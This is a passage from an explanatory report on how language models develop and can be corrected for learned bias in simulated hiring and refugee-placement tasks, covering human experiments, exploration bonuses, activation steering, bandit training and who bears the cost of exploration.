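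The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them set the strength and direction of the bias. In the moderate condition, the bias matched what they had measured in real language models. In the severe condition, the system recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status ones. Other conditions reversed these preferences, so the recommendations went against common stereotypes.

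People chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When biased recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

This experiment tested bias about real racial groups, of the kind that models inherit from their training data, and the recommendations did not come from a system that learned from its own choices. The results are still relevant to learned bias because people followed the recommendations whether or not they matched a stereotype. The direction of a learned bias depends on early luck, so it may not match any stereotype a reviewer would recognise, and reviewers in this study did not reliably resist unfamiliar biases either.

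Participants who took an implicit association test before screening candidates were 13% more likely to choose those who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate groups with ideas, in this case race with status. It is unlikely to help with a model's newly learned preference about applicants from one town, because a human reviewer may have no association with that town to become aware of.

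Unlike the participants in this study, reviewers of a learned bias also have to count hires, because no single recommendation looks unfair. If each village had ten hires and hiring were random, any village would have eight or more of its hires in the same class of job in fewer than one run in a hundred. A reviewer with a table of hires by village and class could therefore spot a strong pattern, but one who approves recommendations one at a time probably would not. Wilson and colleagues did not test this kind of review.

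### Biases that the program does not track

A quota or a count works only for groups someone has listed in advance. In the refugee scenario, the four ethnic groups, four age brackets and three levels of education make 48 kinds of person. With four regions, there are 192 combinations and only 40 placements, so no program could try every combination even once. If the program tracks only ethnicity, the model can still sort people by details the designer did not think to count.

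Even when an algorithm makes the choices, a language model that reads the algorithm's lopsided record might become biased, like the people in Toma City who only watched someone else choose. The model might then pass the bias on when a manager asks which village produces the best doctors. Restructuring also leaves the model's goal unchanged, so if the instructions still reward only good hires, the model has no reason to keep trying other groups once the program stops requiring it.

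## Rewarding exploration

A consultant who earns a point for every good hire has little reason to try another village once one village has produced good hires. An *exploration bonus* adds a reason because it gives extra rewards for options the learner has rarely tried. When Wu and colleagues promised their models such a bonus, stratification fell much more than with any of the appeals to fairness.

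The bonus is a promise in the prompt, perhaps with some extra points in the feedback, and it does not retrain the model. It may therefore work for the same reason a clear instruction does, which would make it a different kind of remedy from one that improves the model's beliefs.

### The mayor's bonus

The prompt announces a hiring initiative in Toma City: "The mayor will pay an extra bonus for more variety in who you hire." It adds that the bonus gets smaller each time the model hires from a group it has already hired from for that job, and that total earnings are the points for good hires plus the bonuses. The announcement leaves out the formula, which is

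$$\text{bonus} = \frac{1}{1+N},$$

where N is the number of earlier hires from the same village in the same class of job. The first Tufa hire in the doctors' class earns a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the tenth 1/10. The bonus does not depend on success, so a failed first hire earns as much as a good hire does in the ordinary game.

These bonuses are large. Suppose each class of job has ten openings. A model that gives each class to a single village earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.9 bonus points per class and 11.7 over the game. A model that divides each class as evenly as it can, with three hires from two of the villages and two from the others, earns 26.7. Both also earn an expected 36 points from good hires, so the first ends with about 48 points and the second with about 63. A model that gave all forty jobs to the Tufa would also earn only 11.7 bonus points. The bonus therefore discourages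 favouring one village for every job, which the stratification index misses.

Wu and colleagues chart the resulting scores without stating them, but they report that Gemini remained biased while almost every other model, with or without reasoning, scored below both the random baseline of 0.25 and people who had played with the same bonus. For a model that started at the average of 1.39, falling below 0.25 is a drop of more than four-fifths. The drop in bias did not reduce the average number of good hires, because every village succeeded 90% of the time in every job.

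To score lower than random hiring on average, a model has to keep track of which villages have had which jobs and distribute the jobs more evenly. So the bonus did more than make the models less likely to stick with an early favourite.

Wu and colleagues don't explain why Gemini was different. One possible reason is that the announcement refers to earlier hires for "that job", while the formula counts hires in the whole class. If the wording is taken literally, hiring a Tufa doctor, a Tufa teacher and a Tufa professor would earn the full bonus each time. With forty openings drawn from twenty jobs, about 17 are the first for their job title, so under this reading the bonus would give a model no reason to change its habits in a large part of the game. Rewording the announcement would be an easy way to test this guess.

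### How large a bonus has to be

To see what size of bonus is enough, take the greedy learner with two groups, A and B, and let it add any bonus to a group's estimated success rate before it chooses. After n successes with A and no failures, A's estimate exceeds that of the untried group B by

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

This gap is 0.17 after one success, 0.25 after two, 0.30 after three and 0.36 after five. Suppose an employer offers a fixed bonus of 0.3 for hiring from a group that has had no hires yet. If A has had one or two successes, the bonus is larger than the gap and the learner tries B. At three successes the bonus only equals the gap, and after more than three it is too small. So a bonus that would work if introduced at the start can fail if the employer adds it after the system has been running for a while. The gap never reaches 0.5, so a fixed bonus of 0.5 would always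 get B a first hire.

If that first hire fails, B's estimate falls to 1/3. The table shows whether each kind of bonus would then get B a second hire, assuming A keeps succeeding nine times in ten. For this column, the employer pays the fixed bonus for whichever group has had fewer hires.

| Bonus | Does B get a first hire? | Does B get a second, if the first fails? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
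| Fixed at 0.3 | Only if A has fewer than three successes | No |
| The mayor's, 1/(1+N) | Yes | No |
| UCB1's uncertainty allowance | Yes | Yes, once A has been hired five times |

The mayor's bonus does worse here than its effect on the language models would suggest. A second hire from B would earn a bonus of 1/2, so B's total is 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83. A's total never drops below 0.9, because its estimate rises towards 0.9 as its bonus shrinks. B's total stays at 0.83 until the learner hires from B again, so the learner never does. Under UCB1, the learner does return to B, because the allowance for B keeps rising while the learner hires from A.

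UCB1's allowance also shrinks when further evidence would hardly change the estimates, whereas a fixed bonus for the less-hired group stays the same size. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) adds a UCB-style allowance to a résumé-screening algorithm, using data on real applicants, but the algorithm is not a language model that reads its own record.

The language models could not have done this example's calculations before their first hire, because the announcement leaves out the formula. A model could follow the announcement more simply by hiring from the village that has had the fewest jobs in the class. Under that rule, a village whose first hire failed gets another chance once the others have had a turn, usually within a few openings. The models' very low scores fit this rule well, but they would also fit a greedy learner that added the mayor's bonus to its estimates.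 That learner would try every village once per class and then neglect the ones that failed, which would leave the index low and the estimates for those villages badly wrong.

### The same bonus with human players

Wu and colleagues took the bonus and its wording from an experiment with people. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) argue in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* that stereotypes can form because exploration has a cost. If this cost is the cause, lowering it should reduce both the bias in hiring and the stereotypes.

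Their main experiment had 403 participants. About half made the forty hiring decisions, while the rest watched the mayor hire at random. The researchers used entropy, with natural logarithms, to measure how evenly the hires spread over the sixteen combinations of village and job class. Complete sorting scores 1.39 and a perfectly even spread scores 2.77. People who chose for themselves averaged 2.17, and the mayor's random hires averaged 2.65.

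After the game, participants rated each village from 1 to 5 on economic success, helpfulness, competence and friendliness. The ratings tended to match the jobs participants had given each village. One participant mostly hired the Aimas as doctors and teachers, the Tufas as lawyers, the Wekis as childcare aides and the Rekus as janitors. This person then rated the Aimas as warm and competent, the Tufas as competent but not warm, the Wekis as warm but not competent, and the Rekus as neither. Bai and colleagues note that individuals varied a lot and that many showed a weaker pattern.

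A second experiment assigned 807 people at random to the ordinary game or to one of three changes:

- The bonus condition used the mayor's announcement, and the feedback after each hire included the bonus, so a good first hire showed 2 points and a good second hire 1.5.
- The low-success condition cut the success rate from 90% to 10% without changing the instructions.
- The restricted condition made two of the four villages unavailable, chosen at random, in 90% of rounds, and blamed travel restrictions.

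The bonus pays people for exploring. A low success rate means they give up less by leaving a familiar group, and the restrictions often force them to leave it. Participants also said how many of 100 future applicants from each village they would recommend for each job. The table combines the averages and effects from the supplement to *Costly Exploration*. The spread of ratings measures how differently a person rated the four villages, so lower figures are closer to the truth.

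| Condition | Evenness of hires | Evenness of future hires | Spread in status and cooperation | Spread in competence and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 2.13 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 1.89 |
| Bonus | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.84 | 1.55 |
| 10% success | 2.55 | 2.52 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| Two villages unavailable | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| Watched random hires (main experiment) | 2.65 | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.53 |

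The bonus moved people most of the way to random hiring. It also reduced the differences between their ratings of the villages to about the level seen in people who had watched random hires. Even random hiring leaves some differences, because chance results and careless answers also affect the ratings. The evidence is strong for status and cooperation but weaker for competence and warmth. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the effect of the bonus on competence and warmth has a p-value of 0.012 in the article and 0.017 in the supplement. Only the article's figure is below the threshold for three comparisons, 0.0167.

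The scores can also be roughly compared with those of the language models. An evenness of 2.53 is 3.65 bits. At most 2 of those bits can come from how the jobs divide among villages, which leaves at least 1.65 for the mix of jobs within a village. The stratification index of the people with the bonus was therefore about 0.35 or a little less, down from 0.84 in the ordinary game. Most of the models, which had previously sorted much more than people, got below 0.25 and so sorted less than people.

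The simulation that preceded the experiment used a different bonus, $1/\sqrt{1+N}$, which falls more slowly. For a third hire, it is 0.58 instead of 0.33. With this bonus, the greedy learner in the example above would return to B, but only after about forty hires from A, which is far too late for a class with ten openings. The simulated agents depended on the bonus less than the greedy learner does because they used Thompson sampling.

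### Better beliefs or a clearer instruction

The models may have hired more evenly because they learned from the extra trials that the villages are equally good. They may instead have pursued variety because it counted towards their total. Or they may have treated the announcement as an instruction, which they would have followed without the reward. The difference matters to an employer because only a model that has learned the villages are equally good has a reason to stop favouring one when nobody is asking for variety.

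There is no direct evidence that the bonus improved the models' beliefs, because Wu and colleagues asked models which group was best at each kind of job only in the game with unequal villages, and without the bonus. The low stratification scores are no substitute for that evidence, since a model that had learned that the villages are equal would have no reason, on that ground alone, to balance its hires more evenly than random hiring would.

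The models also had little evidence, only two or three hires per village in each class. At least one of the ten hires in a class fails in 65% of cases, and a model that treats such small samples as reliable will still rate one village below another.

Wu and colleagues did not test an unpaid request to explore or to vary the hires, so the effect of the payment is harder to separate from that of the instruction. The closest comparisons are the three appeals to fairness, but these differ from the bonus announcement in more than the money. Unlike the appeals, the announcement mentions who has already had which job, which directs the model to that part of its record. Testing the prompt "The mayor would like more variety in who you hire for each kind of job", with no payment, would show how much of the effect remains without the money. Payment is not always necessary, since OLMo explored fully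 when Austin and colleagues told it to explore and warned it about names.

Another test would be to vary the size of the bonus. A smaller bonus should have less effect on a model that weighs the payment against the chance of success, but about the same effect on a model that simply follows the announcement. Larger bonuses produced more varied hiring in the simulations by Bai and colleagues, but Wu and colleagues tried only one size.

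It is unclear whether the models saw the bonus after each hire. The paper describes the feedback message as identical to the ordinary game's, which reports 1 or 0 points, but it also describes the bonus as an addition to that payment. If the message never included the bonus, the models were responding only to the announcement.

The low-success condition provides some indirect evidence that the instruction matters. It changes what players experience but not the text of the rules. People responded to it as strongly as to the bonus, but the models responded to it much less than to the bonus. Models seem to change their hiring more readily when the prompt describes the desired pattern than when experience gives them a reason to explore. The comparison isn't exact, because the low-success test left out the reasoning models.

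In the human experiment, the bonus changed people's beliefs, since their ratings of the villages moved closer together, but it probably had another effect too. During the game, people with the bonus and people with travel restrictions both hired much more evenly than usual. In their imagined future hires, the bonus group kept about nine-tenths of this gain, while the restricted group kept only about half. The two groups rated the villages similarly, so a difference in beliefs is unlikely to explain much of this gap. The more natural explanation is that people in the bonus group still thought the mayor wanted variety.

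The financial incentive was small. In the main experiment, each point earned participants one cent on top of a $3 payment. If the second experiment used the same rate, the difference in pay between completely sorted and completely even hiring was about 15 cents. Participants may have cared about the money or enjoyed raising their score, but they also learned from the announcement what a good consultant in Toma City was supposed to do.

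The future hires come closest to testing what happens after the bonus ends, but they are hypothetical answers from people. Neither study ran an equivalent test on language models, though it would be easy to do. The program could announce after round 40 that the initiative is over, let the game continue for another forty rounds, and ask the model before and after which village is best at each kind of job.

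### A bonus when the groups differ

In the games described so far, all the groups were equally good, so variety did not lower the success rate. Wu and colleagues also tried the bonus in a game in which each village was suited to one class of job, without telling the models which. They found that the bonus can then reduce the success rate, because it penalises a model for repeating a correct match. They say the main difficulty is knowing when to use the bonus, since an employer does not usually know beforehand whether the groups differ.

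The formula lets us calculate how many points a consultant would lose because of the bonus if they already knew every success rate and wanted only to earn the most points. The consultant has ten openings to divide for each of the four classes.

| Success rates of the four villages in a class | Division that earns the most with the bonus | Good hires in 40 rounds with that division |
|---|---|---|
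| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 36.0 |
| 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 33.4 |
| 90%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 26.4 |

Always hiring from the best village would give 36 good hires in each case. When the differences between villages are small, even a perfectly informed consultant should spread the jobs almost as if the villages were the same. When the differences are large, the consultant should make one hire per class from each of the three unsuitable villages, which gives almost ten fewer good hires over the game than always hiring from the best village.

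A learner can also find large differences without a bonus. The simulations in the supplement include agents that use Thompson sampling without one. When one group succeeded 90% of the time in each class and the others 10%, the agent in the published example gave at least 93% of the jobs in every class to that class's most successful group. When the rates were about 90% and 80%, it gave at least 98% of the jobs in every class to one group, but in three of the four classes that group was not the most successful. The mayor's bonus therefore has its largest downside when the groups differ greatly, which is also when a learner that explores a little hardly needs it.

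The fall in success also counts against the idea that the bonus mainly helps models to learn. If it did, the extra trials should have revealed the hidden match between villages and jobs, and the success rate should have risen. A model that maximises its points and one that follows instructions would both keep hiring from unsuitable villages, so the fall alone doesn't distinguish them, but its size could. With success rates of 90% for suitable villages and 10% for unsuitable ones, a model that maximised its points would make about 26 good hires in forty, and a model that rotated through the villages regardless would make 12.

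### When the bonus ends

If an employer stops the bonus after forty rounds, the model has a balanced record, but its hiring may not stay balanced. Suppose all ten hires in a class succeeded, three each from the Tufa and the Aima and two each from the Reku and the Weki. A greedy learner that starts with a uniform prior estimates the success rate at 4/5 for the Tufa and Aima and at 3/4 for the others. It then hires from the Tufa or the Aima, so a difference of a single hire is enough to start the sorting again.

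Keeping the bonus permanently avoids this, but then its size matters more. In the hiring game, the bonus never has to be weighed against anyone's qualifications, but with real applicants it would. Suppose ten Tufa have already had jobs in a class and no Weki has. A Tufa applicant who is certain to succeed is worth 1 + 1/11, or 1.09 points. A Weki applicant with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1 + 1, or 1.10 points, so a model that maximised its points would hire the Weki applicant.

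A smaller bonus would reduce this distortion. If the bonus were halved, the Weki applicant would need a 55% chance of success to be worth more. The halved bonus would still be large enough to get an untried group its first hire in the example with A and B, however many successes A had already had. It is unclear whether it would be large enough for a language model. That depends on whether the models respond to the payment or only to the announcement.

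Like a quota, the bonus covers only the groups included in its formula. It also makes group membership part of the model's task, even though employers often try to keep it out of hiring decisions. Bai and colleagues expect that rewarding demographic diversity may provoke resistance within institutions, and they caution that their online participants may not behave like people who hire for a living.

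## Changing the model by steering or training

The mayor's bonus affects a model only while the announcement is in its prompt. Developers can also alter the model itself, either by training it, which changes its weights, or by *activation steering*, which changes the numbers the model computes as it runs without changing the weights. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so most of this research uses models with published weights.

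### How steering works

In each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Many concepts correspond roughly to a *direction* in these lists, which is a fixed pattern that becomes stronger when the concept is present. To steer a model, researchers:

1. collect contrasting examples, such as the same résumé with names that suggest different races, and record the activations
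2. find a direction that separates the two sets
3. add this direction to the activations, or remove it, while the model processes new text

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. Another way is to train a *linear probe*, which learns a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum predicts which set an example came from. The weights then serve as the direction.

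A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then converts the features back into activations. Training it requires no labelled examples. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. They steer the model by turning the feature up or down before converting back.

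Write h for the activations of a token and u for the direction, scaled to length 1. Adding the direction gives

$$h' = h + \lambda u,$$

where λ sets the strength and a negative λ pushes the opposite way. The product h·u measures how much of the direction h contains, so subtracting (h·u)u removes it. This can leave activations far from anything the model normally computes. Suppose h·u averages 12 for one group's résumés and 10 for the other's. Removal sets it to 0 for everyone. *Affine concept editing* instead sets it to the midpoint b, which is 11 here:

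$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

### Steering compared with prompting

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on Llama-3.3-70B. In one task, the model chose between a sure 50 units of play money and an even chance of winning a prize that varied in size. A player who is indifferent to risk would take the gamble whenever the prize exceeded 100.

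| Method | Prize at which the model switched to the gamble |
|---|---|
| None | About 125 |
| Prompt describing a risk-taking persona | About 20 |
| Prompt with worked examples, from all safe to all risky | 97 to 101 |
| Prompt asking for reasoning | About 140 |
| Two autoencoder features turned up | About 50 to 75, depending on strength |
| Probe direction at various strengths | Anywhere from about 30 to 200 |

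The probe gave the finest control, missing the researchers' target by about 2 units on average. Persona prompts were erratic. Describing the model as "barely risky" had no effect, but describing it as "slightly risky" made it give up a sure 50 for gambles worth little more than 10 on average.

Steering did worse on creative tasks. When the model listed uses for a brick, asking it to reason raised its creativity score by 1.52 points, while turning up three creativity features lowered the score by 0.23. Fan and colleagues also warn that steering too strongly produces nonsense.

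What the probe's direction represents is also less clear than how well it works. The researchers labelled each training example by whether the unsteered model had taken the gamble, which it mostly did when the prize was large. The direction may therefore represent how attractive the gamble is rather than how willing the model is to take risks. A probe for exploration could have a similar problem. Models tend to switch away from a favourite after it fails, so a probe trained on those rounds might detect that the last hire failed. Adding that direction might make a model hire more widely, but only by making it act as if its favourite had done badly.

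None of these tasks involved learning from results. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt by Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare to improve exploration in bandit tasks through "entropic" activation steering. If this method spreads out the model's choices, as its name suggests, it may produce random rather than directed exploration, much as a higher temperature does.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

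The best evidence that steering can reduce bias comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks first tested four anti-bias instructions, which kept racial and gender bias near zero in simple hiring prompts. The bias returned when they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between otherwise identical Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points.

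Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. It was not visible in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

They then applied affine concept editing to four open models. They used a synthetic set of short decision scenarios to find the models' race and gender directions, then edited the activations at every token in every layer while the models judged real résumés. The remaining bias was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

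The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. It lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than half a percentage point each for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B, by 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B, and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. In early trials, Gemma 3 could not give valid answers when the directions were removed instead of moved to the midpoint.

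This is good evidence on inherited bias, although it covers only two races and two genders. The models judged one candidate at a time and never saw the outcomes, so they could not form a learned bias.

### Why a learned bias could survive the edit

A model can make a yes-or-no decision about one candidate without information about the candidate's race. In the hiring game, however, it has to pick one of four villagers, so it needs some way to tell them apart. If it can identify the Tufa applicant, it can also find the earlier Tufa hires in its record and check how they did. Removing a race direction would not interfere with this, because the model's information about the Tufa doesn't depend on that direction.

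A developer could instead find directions for the four villages and edit those. But if the model has to answer with a village's name, an edit that fully hid the villages would leave it unable to answer sensibly, and a partial edit might leave enough information for a preference to form. Numbering the applicants from 1 to 4, in a new order each round, would avoid this problem because the model could choose without naming a village.

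With real groups, the edit might even hide the problem. The models in Wu and colleagues' study sent real ethnic groups to much the same jobs in every run. If the edit removed the expectations behind this pattern but left the group labels readable, the models might sort these groups differently in each run, as they did the invented villages. Results pooled across runs would then look fairer even if each run were as stratified as before.

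Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Fan and colleagues tested steering on a bias that forms during a task. Such an experiment would be simple to set up because Wu and colleagues' hiring game already includes Llama and Qwen models with published weights. It should compare both stratification within each run and variation between runs.

### Training models on bandit tasks

Training could address the lack of exploration more directly, because nobody has to identify the groups beforehand. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate UCB. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Chen and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning and added a reward based on regret.

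| Study | Training signal | Models trained | Effect on performance | Transfer to new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Predicting UCB's next choice | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Win rate rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, against 90.6% for UCB | Training with 5 options helped with 20 |
| Schmied and colleagues | Rewards earned in the task | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Regret fell, but exploration stayed below the level of bandit algorithms | Tic-tac-toe also improved, after separate training |
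| Chen and colleagues | Imitating UCB, or one of three rewards | Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | Regret became comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling | Worked in runs six times longer and with other kinds of payoff |

The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which a model earned significantly more reward. Because it is relative, it does not measure how much regret remains. Nie and colleagues also fitted curves to the regret. After training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as expected of a learner that eventually finds the best option.

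### Imitating UCB

Nie and colleagues generated runs of UCB on simulated tasks and trained the model to predict each choice from the record up to that point. The training minimises

$$-\log \pi(a^{\text{UCB}} \mid \text{record}),$$

averaged over the examples, where π is the probability the model gives to UCB's choice. If UCB turns to a neglected option and the model gives that option a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0. At 90%, it is only 0.1. Training therefore corrects the model most strongly when it is nearly certain to repeat a favourite and UCB would explore.

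A model that copied UCB faithfully would keep trying every group, but the gap between 65.6% and 90.6% shows that this model was far from a perfect copy.

Success also depended on how the program presented the record. In the basic bandit tasks, the 65.6% win rate came from training and testing with a full list of past rounds. With a condensed record, the trained model won only 28.3% of comparisons, about the same as the untrained model with a full list. But in a film recommendation task, where the best choice depended on the user, the trained model won only 28.6% with a full list and 89.3% when a program supplied UCB's estimates and uncertainty allowances.

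The film task is closer to a hiring game with many jobs, since the best applicant may depend on the job. But a program that has calculated UCB's two terms can make the choice itself by adding them. Training a language model to do this last step makes sense mainly if the model also contributes something else, such as an understanding of the applicants' written answers.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that training carries over to harder tasks. After training on easy tasks with five options, the model won 48.4% of comparisons on hard tasks with twenty options, against 34.0% without training. Both sets of tasks were bandit problems with instructions to maximise reward, so the results do not show whether the model would explore when a manager asks for a shortlist without mentioning rewards.

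### Greediness and the gap between knowing and doing

Schmied and colleagues identified three faults in Gemma 2 before trying to correct them. The first was greediness. Even with written reasoning, the 2B model tried only 40% of the ten buttons on average over fifty rounds, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about a quarter.

The researchers call the second fault *frequency bias*, a tendency to repeat whatever choice appears most often in the record, even if it led to poor results. When the record repeated one choice many times, the 2B model made that choice 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. In a hiring task, a model with this fault would favour a village because it had hired from there before, even if none of the early hires had succeeded.

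The third fault was a gap between knowing and doing. A model can describe a sound way to explore and still not follow it. Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to work out UCB's value for each button and then act on the result. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model still chose the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58% of cases (64% in the paper's introduction), and the button UCB would choose in only 21%.

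The researchers then trained the two smaller models on their own reasoning and choices. Training reinforced reasoning that led to higher rewards and penalised invalid answers. Regret fell in both models. The 2B model tried about half of the buttons, 12 percentage points more than before. Its frequency bias also weakened when the record contained up to ten repetitions of a choice, and it repeated that choice 35% of the time, down from 70%. The bias remained high with more repetitions, which is the situation facing a hiring system that has long favoured one group.

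Giving the model an extra reward of 1 during training each time it tried a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Unlike the bonus the mayor promised in a prompt, training on this reward changes the model's weights, so the habit can continue after the reward is removed. However, the model earns the reward only the first time it tries a button, so this training gives it no added reason to return to a group whose first hire failed.

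When trained without reasoning, the 2B model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. In this study, training on UCB's choices worked better than training on rewards and brought regret close to UCB's own.

This kind of training seems well suited to a model that can identify which option to explore but does not choose it. It may help less in larger problems, such as the laboratory experiments that Akke and colleagues studied, where models seem unable to identify the informative options.

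### Training on regret

An ordinary reward is a noisy signal because a good choice can fail and a bad one can succeed. Chen and colleagues reduced the noise with a reward based on the options' true averages, which the designers of a simulated task know. If μ is the average reward of the chosen option, and μ_max and μ_min are the highest and lowest averages, the model receives

$$\tilde r = \frac{\mu - \mu_{\min}}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}}.$$

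If three options have success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, choosing the middle one always earns a reward of 0.5, whether or not that particular choice succeeded. This kind of reward made training more efficient when payoffs were noisy. A third kind, which gave 1 for choosing the same option as UCB and 0 otherwise, produced the most consistent improvement. Reinforcement learning also transferred better to new kinds of payoff than direct imitation did.

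Another approach trains a model to minimise its regret over a whole sequence of choices. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) examined the regret of existing models in repeated decisions and games, and found simple cases in which GPT-4 fails. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) describes a "regret loss" for training and cites a follow-up in which regret-based signals helped models adapt in tasks with a single decision-maker.

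The 2026 paper also proposes a loss based on *swap regret*, the extra reward a learner could have gained by consistently replacing one choice with another, such as hiring an Aima applicant every time it hired a Tufa applicant. The paper is mainly about games between several agents, where low swap regret leads towards a stable outcome. Its case study uses a single-layer model, so it provides little evidence about how a full language model would hire.

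### Why lower regret does not mean less stratification

Swap regret, like ordinary regret, is zero for every choice when all groups are equally good. The reward that Chen and colleagues used has a related problem, because its formula divides zero by zero if every group succeeds 90% of the time. A designer would have to choose a value for this case, and any fixed value would reward complete stratification as much as even hiring.

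Ties like this are also almost absent from the training tasks. In one of the two sets that Chen and colleagues used, each of five options has a random success rate between 0 and 1, so the best option beats the second-best by about 17 percentage points on average. Training on such tasks teaches a model to find the best option and keep choosing it, which is the habit that leads to learned bias.

Chen and colleagues found a more direct reason for concern. Training lowered average regret but made the models more likely to abandon exploration early and miss the best option. In these tasks, models rewarded for matching UCB even got more reward on average than UCB did, partly by giving up on options after a few poor results, a pattern known as the hot stove effect.

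UCB itself may be a poor teacher for this purpose. Chen and colleagues used a version with a much smaller uncertainty allowance than UCB1:

$$\bar X_i + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{T_i}}.$$

In the example where B's first hire fails and A keeps succeeding nine times in ten, UCB1 returns to B once A has had five hires. The version with the smaller allowance returns only once A has had 67, which is more hires than the hiring game or the 50-round training runs allow. A model could copy this teacher perfectly and still never hire B again.

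None of the three training studies measured stratification, because their options were things like buttons, clothes and films. Training might reduce stratification in some models, particularly those that learn to try every option several times. To find out, researchers would have to run the hiring game on the same model before and after training and compare the scores.

### What the training goals leave out

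A developer could penalize stratification, the sorting of groups into different jobs, during training. The training tasks would then need to include some groups that are equally good and some that are not, so that the model does not learn to ignore real differences. Even then, the model might learn to balance its hires without learning that the groups are equal, as it might under the mayor's bonus.

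Rewarding accurate estimates would target beliefs more directly. At the end of each simulated run, the model could be prompted to estimate every group's success rate and rewarded for accuracy. A model that had tried only one group would usually estimate the others poorly. But if every training task had equal groups, the model could learn to give the same estimate for all of them without trying any. None of the three training studies rewarded accurate estimates, so a model trained with their methods could choose well and still have false beliefs about the options it rarely tried.

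It is also unclear how these methods would affect the models that stratify most. The trained models had at most 9 billion parameters, apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose size Google has not disclosed. In a much more capable model such as o3, the sorting may come from careful inference based on a few results, and training that stops a small model from copying its record would not necessarily change that.

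## What exploration costs and who bears it

Most tests of these remedies used equally good groups, so a model lost nothing by trying a group it had neglected. Real options often differ in quality, and exploration then gives some jobs to people less likely to succeed at them. The number of extra failures depends on how much the model explores and whether it already favours the better group.

### Success rates of 90% and 60%

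Suppose hires from group A succeed 90% of the time and hires from group B 60% of the time. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each group applies for a single job. The program chooses between them by coin toss in a fixed share of rounds, called the exploration rate, and otherwise hires from the group the model favours. If the exploration rate is 20% and the model favours A, then A gets 36 jobs on average and B gets 4. The expected number of failures is 36 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 5.2, compared with 4 without exploration.

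| Exploration rate | Failures if the favourite is A | Failures if the favourite is B | Failures if both groups succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 14.8 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

These figures are for a favourite that never changes, so they leave out the main benefit of exploring. If a model starts out favouring B, explores 20% of the time and corrects its mistake after 20 rounds, it ends with about 10 failures instead of 16. Exploration prevents six failures when the favourite is wrong and adds 1.2 when it is right, so it reduces failures on average if the favourite is wrong more than about one time in six. Such errors are not rare, since a greedy learner that happens to start with B never tries A in at least one run in five.

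### Who bears the cost

The 1.2 extra failures are an average, but they affect particular people. In the four rounds that go to B, four applicants from A lose a job, and on average 3.6 of them would have succeeded at it. Four applicants from B get a job, and on average 1.6 of them fail. If the job is teaching or medicine, pupils or patients also suffer from the poor match. A model that never explores also does harm that the count of failures leaves out. It turns away all 40 applicants from B, although 24 of them would have succeeded.

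In hiring, most applicants want the job, so much of the harm from exploration falls on the person passed over. In the resettlement scenario that Wu and colleagues used, more of it falls on the person chosen. A refugee whom the program sends to an unfamiliar region, partly to find out whether people like them do well there, may spend years in the wrong place. The harms and benefits also come at different times. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* describes how online learning algorithms may give current users a worse experience in order to make better decisions later. An employer that explores only in January disadvantages January's applicants to gain information that helps those who apply in June.

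Exploration is therefore an experiment on people, and a program often decides who takes part. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) called this autonomous experimentation. They worried that such systems were moving into services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care, and that the particular risks had received too little attention. Slides from their talk list three principles: respect for persons (protecting people's autonomy), beneficence (minimising risk to them) and justice (distributing risk fairly).

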